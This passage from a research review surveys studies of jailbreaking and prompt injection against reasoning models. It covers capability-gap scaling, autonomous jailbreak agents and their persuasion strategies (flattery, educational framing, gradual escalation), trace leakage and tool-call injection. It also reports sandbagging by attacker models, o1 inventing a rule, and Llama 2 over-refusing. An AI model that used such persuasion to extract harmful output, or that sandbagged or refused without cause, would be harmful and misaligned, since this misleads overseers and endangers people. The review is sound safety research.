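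McDonald and colleagues then tested a real reasoning model that accepts images, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, using budget forcing to fix the length of its reasoning trace. Longer thinking gave the original model little protection, but after the team retrained the part that processes images, longer thinking significantly raised the model's accuracy on attacked images. For a picture of a weevil, the retrained model's trace contained 28 mentions of the insect's characteristic snout. The original model's trace contained four, concluded that there was no snout and ended in a wrong answer.

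The hypothesis would explain why thinking works well against some attacks and poorly against others. If it also holds for text, reasoning would add to earlier safety training but could not replace it. But McDonald and colleagues mostly tested small vision models, and repeating a reminder is rather different from reasoning. They did not test whether the models refuse harmful requests. They also warn that adversarial training can make a model worse on ordinary inputs.

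Newer models show no consistent benefit from thinking. In July 2026, Anthropic published prompt injection results for several Claude models, tested with thinking on and off and without the extra safeguards in its products. Attackers had many tries at each scenario, and the table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model and setting | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
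| Opus 4.8, browser use | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, browser use | 3.70% | 4.30% |

For Opus 4.8, thinking more than halved the attack success rate in coding but nearly doubled it in browser use. For the more robust Opus 5, it made little difference in either setting. Switching between the two models had a far larger effect than turning thinking on. These tests cover only prompt injection, and they compare thinking with no thinking rather than short traces with long ones. Even so, they make it hard to recommend longer thinking as a general defence. Anthropic offered its later model, Claude Fable 5.1, only with thinking enabled, so its customers could not turn thinking off.

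### When an attacker can read the trace

In all the results so far, an attack counts as successful only if it affects the model's answer or actions. Wu and colleagues pointed out that this assumes the attacker cannot see the trace, so they scored the traces of their 12 models separately, counting a failure whenever the trace contained the unsafe material, whatever the final answer.

By this measure, longer thinking made the models less robust. R1-Qwen-14B's score on prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of thinking to below 20% with 16,000. Its score for keeping secrets fell by roughly 60%, and the models' scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%. Wu and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law.

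They give a simple mathematical reason to expect it. Suppose that every token in the trace has at least a probability $p$ of being unsafe, whatever the model has written before it. The chance that a given token is safe is then at most $1 - p$. The chance that all $L$ tokens are safe is the product of these chances, so it is at most $(1 - p)^L$. It follows that

$$\Pr[\text{at least one unsafe token}] \geq 1 - (1 - p)^L$$

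If $p = 0.0001$, or one chance in 10,000 per token, the bound is $1 - 0.9999^{100} \approx 1\%$ for a trace of 100 tokens and $1 - 0.9999^{16{,}000} \approx 80\%$ for a trace of 16,000 tokens.

This holds even if the tokens are not independent, but it requires the strong assumption that the risk per token never falls below $p$. A model that has decided to refuse may write thousands more tokens with almost no chance of producing anything unsafe. If the risk were one in 10,000 for each of the first 500 tokens and zero after that, the total would stay at about 5% however long the trace became. Budget forcing might keep the risk from falling, because each "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider a decision it has already made. The bound also treats a single token as unsafe, although usable instructions for causing harm take many tokens.

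The direction of the result follows partly from how Wu and colleagues scored the traces. If a single unsafe passage makes a trace a failure, adding text can never turn a failure into a success. The size of the drop is more informative, and it varied a lot between tasks.

An unsafe passage in a trace is not always harmful in practice. With prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the model's final output or actions. The model may discuss the planted instruction in its trace, or even work out the answer to it, and then ignore it. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the steep drop for R1-Qwen-14B less worrying than it looks. A password, however, is no longer secret once it appears in a trace that the attacker can read. With harmful requests, the danger depends on what the trace contains. A trace that only names the kind of harm in order to reject it gives the user nothing useful,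 but one that works through detailed instructions has supplied them even if it ends in a refusal.

Models differ in how often they give a safe answer after harmful reasoning. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that most frontier models rarely wrote harmful reasoning. When they did, the final answer tended to become more harmful too, so this pattern may be fairly uncommon in these models.

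### Whether to show or hide the trace

The case for hiding traces is strongest when the model has secrets in its prompt or might draft dangerous material before refusing. When Wu and colleagues wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hid the raw trace, while xAI's commercial service for Grok exposed it. Makers of open models cannot really hide the trace, because anyone who runs such a model can read everything it writes.

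Hiding the trace also prevents users from checking how the model reached its answer, and outside researchers cannot tell whether it refused for a good reason or invented a rule, as o1 did with the study plan. These drawbacks may well outweigh the added safety if the model has no confidential information and rarely writes anything harmful in its trace. Where the risk is higher, a developer can show users only a summary of the trace, as OpenAI did with o1-preview, but the summary must leave out the unsafe material.

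Some risks remain even if nobody outside the company sees the trace. Many reasoning models can use tools while they think, for example to search the web or control a device. An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page may get the model to take a harmful action before it writes an answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools from within the trace. Phi-4-reasoning resisted all the attacks with a budget of 100 tokens and about 87% of them with 8,000. These models had no real tools and had not been trained to use them in this way, so the experiment demonstrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is in commercial products.

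Attackers can also get a model to reveal a hidden trace. Wu and colleagues cite a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini disclose their reasoning. Both models did so at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The rate is low, but an attacker who can automate the attempts may need only one success. Hiding the trace therefore doesn't make it safe to put passwords or other secrets in the prompt.

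## May 2025: how the abilities of attacker and target decide the outcome

The experiments with longer thinking changed how much the target reasoned, while the attacker mostly stayed the same. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues varied both the attacker and the target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, first posted in May 2025 and later revised. They wanted to know how much more capable than its attacker a target has to be before jailbreaking by ordinary conversation stops working.

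### More than 600 pairs of models

The attackers were 22 open models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training, because safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, which would have made some strong attackers look weak. The 29 targets were the original versions of the same 22 models plus seven commercial models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

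The attackers used PAIR, Crescendo, persuasion-based rewriting and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which extends PAIR by pursuing several versions of a prompt at once and dropping the weakest. They tried the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each attacker-target pair. To save money, they ran only some methods against the commercial models. A judge that took no part in the attacks scored the answers.

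The measure of general ability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. The attackers scored between 15% and 62%, and the commercial reasoning models all scored higher.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if their orderings matched, was at least 0.84. Some of the rise reflects basic competence, because an attempt failed automatically if the attacker did not write its prompt in the required format. When the researchers repeated the PAIR attacks on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, every attacker did better than on HarmBench, but stronger attackers still did best. The correlation for PAIR alone was weaker, at 0.62 on ClearHarm and 0.67 on HarmBench.

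For each target, the researchers took the highest success rate any attacker achieved. This rate fell slowly as the target's score approached 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and then dropped steeply. Panfilov and colleagues concluded that success depends mainly on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target.

### The capability gap as a formula

A straight line is a poor model of a success rate, because it eventually predicts values below 0% or above 100%. The researchers therefore converted both success rates and test scores with the logit function:

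$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit is zero when $p$ is 0.5, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. If the attacker scores $m_a$ on MMLU-Pro and the target scores $m_t$, the capability gap $\delta$ is the difference between the logits of the two scores:

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(m_a) - \operatorname{logit}(m_t)$$

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logit of the attack success rate (ASR), which gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, for the success rate itself:

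$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(k\,\delta + b)}}$$

The slope $k$ sets how quickly success changes with the gap. The intercept $b$ sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, so a well-guarded target has a low $b$.

In a hypothetical example, three attackers of different ability try to jailbreak a target that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro and has $k = 1.5$ and $b = 1$.

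| Attacker's score (invented) | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 93% |
| 50% | 0 | 73% |
| 25% | −1.10 | 34% |

The attacker loses 25 points with each step down the table, but the success rate drops first by 20 points and then by 39.

The curves fitted some targets much better than others. They explained 82% of the variation in success between attackers for Qwen 2.5 32B, but only 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% for o3. Panfilov and colleagues found that the curve for the Qwen 2.5 family closely matched results against the commercial reasoning models. That curve may therefore predict the general level of success against such a model fairly well, but it is much less reliable for ranking attackers.

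The curve also depends on the attack method. Stronger methods worked across larger gaps, and TAP was the strongest overall. A better method could therefore make a target easier to jailbreak even if neither model changed.

### Social-science scores and attacking skill

The attackers' success correlated more strongly with their MMLU-Pro scores in what the researchers call social sciences, such as psychology, philosophy and health, than with their scores in STEM subjects. The researchers suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion, much as human fraudsters do. They want developers to test models for these skills before release.

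They do not claim that social-science ability causes attacking skill. Capable models score higher on nearly everything, so all the correlations were high, and the comparison depends on the differences between those correlations.

The STEM scores may also have been less reliable. Removing the safety training raised Qwen 2.5 32B's chemistry score from 31% to 49%, although it presumably added no knowledge of chemistry. Its psychology score fell by only three points. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which is probably a bigger handicap in physics than in psychology. Unreliable scores correlate less strongly with other measures, so the stronger correlations for the social sciences could be partly an artefact.

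### One test score for both attack and defence

The researchers used MMLU-Pro scores for the targets, although these do not measure safety training, because developers rarely disclose how much they spend on safety. The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were far more robust than their scores predicted. When attacker and target are equally capable, the fitted curves give a success rate of about 2% against Llama 2 7B and 95% against Qwen 2.5 32B. The capability gap is zero in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

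Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 2 often refused harmless requests too, and they point to signs that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. Llama 2 may therefore have been robust partly because it refused too many requests in general. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

Safety training may also explain some of the commercial targets' resistance. o3 learned to refuse through deliberative alignment, unlike the open models, so they differed in more than general ability. The test scores are not fully comparable either. The researchers tested the open models themselves, without a chain of thought, but took the commercial models' scores from a public leaderboard and developers' documents. If the reasoning models could think before answering in those tests, the study overstates their lead over the open models.

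None of the attackers was a reasoning model, so the study could not show whether planning in a thinking trace makes a model a better attacker than expected from its MMLU-Pro score. Hagendorff and colleagues tested this soon afterwards.

### Weaker human testers and stronger open attackers

If the gap in ability decides the outcome, an attacker that stays the same will succeed less often as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues applied this to human testers. They assumed that a human tester's ability is equivalent to an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and used a typical curve, with $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, to predict success against future models. They forecast that human testing will become less and less effective once models surpass people in general ability.

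The timing is very uncertain, partly because the forecast's intercept does not match the study's own table of results. Without the same four Llama models, the table's median intercept is 1.23 and its median slope is 1.45. Against an equally capable target, a tester succeeds on 31% of requests using the forecast's values and 77% using the table's medians. For the tester's success to fall to 10%, the target would have to score about 95% on MMLU-Pro using the forecast's values and about 99% using the table's. Small differences in score matter a great deal at that end of the scale, where a rise from 98% to 99% changes the logit as much as a rise from 50% to 67%.

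A test score is also a strange way to describe a human tester, since someone can be very good at jailbreaking and know little chemistry. The researchers acknowledge that people also learn from one request to the next. The four attack methods start afresh each time.

By the same reasoning, a deployed model becomes more vulnerable as stronger open models appear, because anyone can download one and use it as an attacker. The deployed model may stay the same for months in the meantime. In the invented example, replacing an attacker that scores 50% with one that scores 75% raises the success rate from 73% to 93%. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest their deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. Safety tests from before the release would be a poor guide to how well a system resists the new attackers.

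### Tests of the predictions in 2026

Later results support the general idea that ability matters, but they also include several failed predictions. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had five attacking models try to persuade Qwen3.5-397B to write essays against the scientific consensus, for example on evolution. Each attacker had 60 conversations of five turns. The old, small Qwen 2.5 7B got the essay in 6 conversations and Claude Opus 4.7 in 24, which is the expected order. But three Qwen 3.5 models got it in 16, 16 and 17, even though the largest was about 100 times the size of the smallest.

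Some of these attackers refused to take part. None of the Qwen 3.5 models would ask the target for an essay denying the Holocaust, one of the six topics, so their scores partly reflect their own safety training. Panfilov and colleagues had avoided this problem by removing their attackers' safety training.

The choice of target made a larger difference. Every attacker Nogueira and colleagues tried got Qwen 2.5 7B to write the essay in at least 78% of conversations. They attribute this mainly to the model's older safety training, because changing the target's size within the Qwen 3.5 family changed the success rate by at most nine percentage points. In their main experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the essay in 51% of conversations and Grok 4.20 in only 11%, although the researchers consider them similarly capable.

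*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) came closer to the original design. The attackers were open Qwen models of 27 and 32 billion parameters without safety training, and the targets were three much more capable Claude models. The attackers used TAP and persuasion against all three targets on the same 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Some targets often returned no answer, so the table also gives success rates for only the prompts they answered.

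| Target | TAP, all | TAP, answered only | Persuasion, all | Persuasion, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

The capability gap predicts these low rates for attackers so far behind their targets, but it does not predict that Fable 5.1, the newest target, would be the least robust. Leaving out unanswered prompts removes much of its disadvantage compared with Fable 5 under TAP, but the difference under persuasion remains very large. Franco considers the size of the difference uncertain because Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker than the other two targets did. Despite the low rates, models running on local hardware got more than 3,200 harmful answers out of the three targets across all the attacks in the study, with no human expert involved.

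Most of the other evidence from 2026 concerns prompt injection, where safety training and general ability may interact differently. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models as both attackers and targets. Google's Gemini 4 Argon attacked every target more successfully than weaker Gemini models did, and when it was the target, almost all the successful attacks came from Gemini 4 Argon itself. But capable open models such as Kimi K3 resisted very few attacks.

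As Panfilov and colleagues had warned, special training can also break the link between an attacker's success and its general ability. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this on a very large scale, training GPT-5.5 to find prompt injections. The resulting model succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 itself, a difference that a general benchmark would probably not have revealed. It also outperformed human testers, although the researchers note that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses.

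The best evidence on human testers comes from the contest that supplied those scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored higher on graduate-level science questions were only slightly more robust, and with 13 models the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier contest, also reports "minimal to no consistent correlation" between capability and robustness.

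Within the Claude family, however, the order was as predicted, with Opus the most robust and Haiku the least. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. This conclusion is consistent with the large differences in intercept between Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. It means a developer cannot infer a new model's robustness from its benchmark scores.

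Wallace and colleagues reran human attacks from the contest on the newer GPT-5.6, and none worked. This fits the forecast that human testers will become less effective, but people had written those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 against its specialised attacker, so the model's resistance may come more from that training than from its general ability.

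## August 2025 to February 2026: reasoning models as autonomous jailbreak agents

The attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study followed published attack methods. Hagendorff and colleagues instead gave reasoning models one set of written instructions and let them plan and hold the conversations themselves. They released a preprint in August 2025, and *Nature Communications* published the final article on 5 February 2026. They concluded that reasoning models turn jailbreaking from specialist work into cheap work that non-experts can do.

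### Design of the study

The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each tried to jailbreak nine targets, including ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both an attacker and a target.

The researchers had Grok 3 write 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, drugs, weapons and self-harm, and checked them by hand. They put one request at a time into the attacker's system prompt, along with its instructions. The target never received the request itself, so the attacker had to choose its own wording. Every conversation began with a greeting and lasted ten turns. Unlike PAIR's targets, the target had the whole conversation so far in its context.

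This produced 4 × 9 × 70 = 2,520 conversations and 25,200 answers. Three judge models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored every answer for harm from 0 to 5, and their average scores were close to the researchers' own on a sample of 100. Hagendorff and colleagues reserved the top score for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, which is stricter than counting any harmful answer. They could not check most of the harmful answers for accuracy, so a 5 means only that an answer looked usable.

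The researchers held one conversation for each combination of attacker, target and request, with the models' randomness setting at zero. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much the outcome would vary if someone repeated the same conversation under ordinary settings.

### What the 97.14% means

The study's main result is an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of 70 requests. A request counted as a success if at least one pairing of attacker and target produced a top-scoring answer. With 36 pairings of ten turns each, every request had 360 chances to succeed.

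A pooled rate like this can be very high even if most conversations fail. If every pairing had a 10% chance of success on each request, independently of the other pairings, the expected pooled rate would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{36} \approx 97.7\%$$

The persuasion experiments by Nogueira and colleagues provide a real example. They used three models as both attackers and targets on six topics, with ten conversations for each combination. The target wrote an essay against the scientific or historical consensus in 155 of the 540 conversations, or 29%. The counting method behind the 97.14% would give a rate of 100%, because every topic had at least one such essay. Holocaust denial had only one in 90 conversations.

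Hagendorff and colleagues also report the share of individual answers that got the top score, which ranged from 2.31% for drug requests to 7.89% for cybercrime. Each conversation had ten answers, and a successful one contained at least one top-scoring answer, so the share of successful conversations can be at most ten times the share of top-scoring answers. That limit is 23% for drug requests and 79% for cybercrime, though the true figure for cybercrime is probably well below 79% because some successful conversations contained several top-scoring answers.

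*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, omits this distinction when it cites the result. It gives 97.14% as the "overall success rate" without explaining that the figure pools all the pairings, so a reader could easily conclude that nearly every attempt works.

### Results by attacker and target

The rates for individual models are pooled too. An attacker's rate is the share of requests for which it got a top-scoring answer from at least one of the nine targets. A target's rate is the share for which at least one of the four attackers succeeded. The table shows all four attackers and seven of the targets, with confidence intervals from the preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues.

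| Model | Role | Requests with a top score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90% | 81–95% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87.14% | 77–93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71.43% | 60–81% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 12.86% | 7–23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90% | 81–95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 71.43% | 60–81% |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 71.43% | 60–81% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61.43% | 50–72% |
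| o4-mini | Target | 34.29% | 24–46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 32.86% | 23–45% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2.86% | 1–10% |

DeepSeek-R1's 90% is the share of requests for which it jailbroke at least one target, so it depends heavily on the weakest targets. An attacker that could jailbreak only DeepSeek-V3 might still score close to 90%. DeepSeek-R1's success rate against a typical target could therefore be lower. Its results differ from Grok 3 Mini's by only two requests, which is too few to rank them.

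The targets differed far more. Together, the four attackers got top-scoring answers from DeepSeek-V3 on 63 of the 70 requests and from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two. Claude refused in about half of its answers and DeepSeek-V3 in about 4%. Other targets often added a disclaimer saying, for example, that the material was fictional or for educational purposes. Grok 3 did this in 60% of its answers, but Hagendorff and colleagues note that it was still easy to jailbreak.

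As a control, the researchers sent each request directly to the targets. Even DeepSeek-V3, which gave the most top-scoring answers, did so for only three of the 70 requests. The conversations clearly made a large difference, but the comparison exaggerates it because a target had one chance to fail on each direct request and 40 in the main experiment.

Claude 4 Sonnet was the most resistant model in the study, but it had the third-highest average harm score on the direct requests, at 0.457 out of 5. A test that used only direct requests would have ranked it among the less safe models.

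### How the attackers behaved

Two research assistants read a sample of conversations and sorted the attackers' persuasion strategies into nine categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested a tenth and then labelled the attackers' messages. It found flattery or rapport-building in 84.75% of cases, an educational or research framing in 68.56%, a hypothetical framing in 65.67% and dense technical language in 44.42%.

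These frequencies measure how often the attackers tried each strategy, not whether it worked. A strategy that appears in 85% of messages will also appear in most of the successful ones, even if it contributes nothing. Gemini also labelled each message separately, so it could not identify strategies that developed over several messages. Hagendorff and colleagues list one of these, gradual escalation, among the five main techniques, but they could not measure its frequency from these labels.

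The attackers also behaved differently after a successful jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped seeking harmful material. It sometimes recognised the jailbreak and withdrew on ethical grounds, and sometimes just summarised the target's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and asked nothing more, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail and practical applications.

Grok 3 Mini therefore had the highest average harm score over all turns, 2.19 compared with 1.85 for DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests. The average includes the harmless opening turns and any turns after a success, so it partly measures persistence.

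Qwen3 235B mostly failed as an attacker. Against its instructions, it often told the target what it was going to ask or explained its strategy, and the target could then refuse. It also got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Targets refused 2,003 times in its conversations (about 32% of their answers), compared with 801 times (13%) in Gemini's.

### Whether reasoning was essential

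The journal article added a second control with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker. Hagendorff and colleagues chose it because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse the role, and they gave it the same instructions as the reasoning models. Only four of the targets' 900 answers got the top score. The researchers took this to mean that advanced reasoning is "indeed essential" for high success rates.

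DeepSeek-V3's four top scores in 900 answers can't be compared directly with DeepSeek-R1's 90%, which counts requests rather than individual answers. The rates by category, from 2.31% to 7.89%, do count individual answers, and at those rates 900 answers would include between 21 and 71 top scores. DeepSeek-V3's four are fewer by a factor of about 5 to 18, which is a large difference but much smaller than the one between 0.4% and 90%.

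DeepSeek-V3's result can also be converted into a share of requests for comparison. With nine targets and ten turns, 900 answers correspond to ten requests. The four top scores must have come from between one and four requests, so DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 10% to 40% of its requests. This is well below the rates of the three successful reasoning models, but the range includes Qwen3 235B's 12.86%.

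DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.885 on average harm, compared with 0.55 for the reasoning model Qwen3 235B. Reasoning was therefore not enough to make Qwen3 a good attacker.

DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, scored about half as much as DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model. That comparison is the study's best evidence that reasoning helps, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. The researchers had refined the instructions for reasoning models through extensive pretesting, and a different prompt might suit a non-reasoning model better. The study also tested only one non-reasoning attacker, on ten requests, which is a narrow basis for calling reasoning essential.

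Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *SIRAJ*, using the same attacker model, Qwen3-8B, with its thinking turned on and off. The attacker rewrote test cases to make AI agents with access to tools such as email take a harmful action. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against agents built on three OpenAI models.

| Target | Attacker without reasoning | Attacker with reasoning |
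|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 25.5% |
| o4-mini | 23.3% | 36.8% |

Reasoning increased the attacker's success rate by between a quarter and nearly three fifths, but the attacker often succeeded without it. The task differs from persuading a chat model over ten turns, where planning ahead may matter more. The attacker also had a library of known strategies, so it did not have to invent its own.

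More reasoning did not always make attacks more effective. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces were wordy and repetitive, and that the model attacked more effectively when they made it reason in a fixed format. They then trained Qwen3-8B, first on successful examples in that format and then with reinforcement learning. This roughly doubled its success rate and raised it above that of DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 80 times as many parameters.

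Earlier automated attacks had reached high success rates without reasoning models. X-Teaming, for example, used a separate planner, verifier and prompt optimiser. A reasoning model can apparently do much of that work itself. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger claim that reasoning is essential.

Some of DeepSeek-R1's success may also come from its weak safety training. In April 2025, before the Hagendorff preprint, Reddy (2025) reported in *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents* that the model was very good at writing jailbreaks for other models and extremely willing to comply with harmful requests itself.

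### How much the attackers did on their own

Hagendorff and colleagues call the attackers fully autonomous because nobody intervened once a conversation had started. But the instructions the attackers received beforehand described how a multi-turn attack works, explained what to do after a refusal and suggested persuasion strategies. When the researchers gave an attacker only a brief order to jailbreak the target, it did not appear able to succeed.

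The researchers criticise GOAT, Meta's earlier attacker, because its instructions define the strategies in advance and so limit what it can try. But their own attackers mostly used the strategies suggested to them, "showing little additional creativity", so the two designs are more similar than the word "autonomous" implies. The researchers' design is still simpler, since it used off-the-shelf models and no scripted chain of thought.

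Newer models may need less guidance. Nogueira and colleagues gave their attacker models only the position to argue, a rough plan for five turns and one fallback. Claude Opus 4.7 came up with kinds of persuasion that its instructions did not mention. But the task was easier, because the targets only had to write a one-sided essay, not detailed instructions for causing harm.

The claim that non-experts can now jailbreak models also depends on the instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues did not test whether a non-expert could write them, and their pretesting suggests that this takes some skill. But the same instructions worked for nearly all the requests and against most of the targets, so once an expert has written them, anyone with a copy can reuse them. The journal article therefore withholds the instructions and the requests, although researchers can ask for them.

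### Attackers that refuse or withdraw

An attacking model's own safety training can interfere with its attacks. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew after a successful jailbreak, and Qwen3 235B sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to cause. The same problem appeared in preliminary tests reported in *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), where GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack.

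When the attacker refuses, the target faces no attack in that turn, but a careless analyst will count the turn as a successful defence. Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to stop it refusing, but it still refused three times in 15 conversations. All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that target faced fewer attacks than it otherwise would have. Fine-tuned attackers also tended to drift from their goal in long conversations, much as Qwen3 235B had.

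Nogueira and colleagues measured how often each attacker's first message included a request for the essay. The rate was 100% for Grok 4.20, 97% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for Qwen3.5-397B. Despite having the highest rate, Grok 4.20 got the essay in only 12% of its conversations, compared with 34% for Qwen3.5-397B and 41% for Opus 4.7.

An attacker model can also hold back without openly refusing. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), researchers asked the session under attack to also write the next attack. Because the adversarial purpose was apparent to the model, it sometimes refused openly and sometimes wrote deliberately weak attacks, which is known as sandbagging. Counting refusals would not detect sandbagging.

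Qwen3 235B's result is hard to interpret for the same reason. The model may have been bad at keeping a secret, or its safety training may have inclined it to protect the target. If safety training was the cause, a version without it could be a much better attacker, and the 12.86% would be a poor measure of how well the model can persuade.

Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train models not to act as jailbreak agents. This could work for models that a company hosts itself, but a model that stops only after a successful jailbreak offers little protection, because the user already has the harmful answer. People can remove the safety training from open models. Refusals also hinder legitimate safety testing, which needs attackers that try hard.

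### Tests with newer models in 2026

All the target models in the Hagendorff study are now old. The closest follow-up with newer models is an experiment that Nogueira and colleagues published in May 2026, although they did not test whether reasoning helped the attackers. Opus 4.7 persuaded a second copy of itself to write the requested essay in 65% of conversations, the highest rate of any pairing. Attackers succeeded much less often on the most sensitive topics. Across all pairings, the targets wrote 53 of 90 essays denying evolution but only 10 of 90 against vaccines.

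The result for Opus 4.7 as a target partly reflects what the model treats as acceptable. In 17% of conversations, it wrote an essay in response to the first message, before the attacker had applied any pressure. It also often insisted on keeping a note that the text was one-sided, but the judge still counted these essays as successes. Counting essays with such a note as acceptable would lower the success rate.

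Owiredu-Ashley ran a small test with typical harmful requests, such as phishing emails. The fine-tuned Llama attacker jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. The test had too few conversations to rank the models, but it shows that an older, non-reasoning attacker could jailbreak even these newer targets.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a larger study, tested the leading models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets in 21 scenarios. Each model attacked the others and copies of itself. Most of the scenarios involved prompt injection or protected information, so they are not jailbreaks in the strict sense. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept the history of earlier rounds, but the target started each round without it.

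The attackers succeeded in 108 of 945 contests, or 11.43%. The success rate against each target was 0% to 1% in the first round and 7.9% to 16.8% after 15 rounds. Learning from the target's replies helped the attackers considerably. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won none.

Jain and colleagues also pooled the three attackers' results. For any given target, the three together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone, using three times as many contests. Different models find different weaknesses, so combining attackers is a good way to discover what can go wrong. The Hagendorff study's 97.14% is useful in the same way because it measures how many kinds of request at least one target will answer.

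When Jain and colleagues let the target remember earlier rounds, attacks succeeded less often, in 17 of 54 contests compared with 31 of 54. Even when they adapted the attacker's instructions to the longer dialogue, it won only 8. A target with a memory can presumably notice that someone keeps asking for the same thing. This result conflicts with Hagendorff and colleagues' assumption that a shared conversation history helps the attacker by letting it spread its persuasion over several messages. However, the experiment covered only three scenarios, none of them a request for harmful instructions, so it does not settle whether a target's memory makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed.

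Other results suggest that continuing the same conversation soon stops helping. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, 26% of conversations had produced an essay by the third turn, and the last two turns added only about two percentage points. Three of Owiredu-Ashley's four successes came in the first round. Hagendorff and colleagues found that extending conversations beyond ten turns did not raise the success rate, although they suggest elsewhere in the article that longer conversations might. By contrast, Jain and colleagues' attackers, which had a fresh target each round, were still finding new successes when they reached the 15-round limit.

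*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is an exception to this pattern. Its targets also received each prompt with no record of earlier attempts, but the successful attacks usually needed only one or two refinements.

### "Alignment regression"

Hagendorff and colleagues call the wider danger "alignment regression". They fear that each generation of more capable models could weaken alignment overall, because people can use the new models' reasoning to break the safety mechanisms of earlier ones. They contrast this with a hope they attribute to the deliberative alignment paper, that more capable models will be easier to align.

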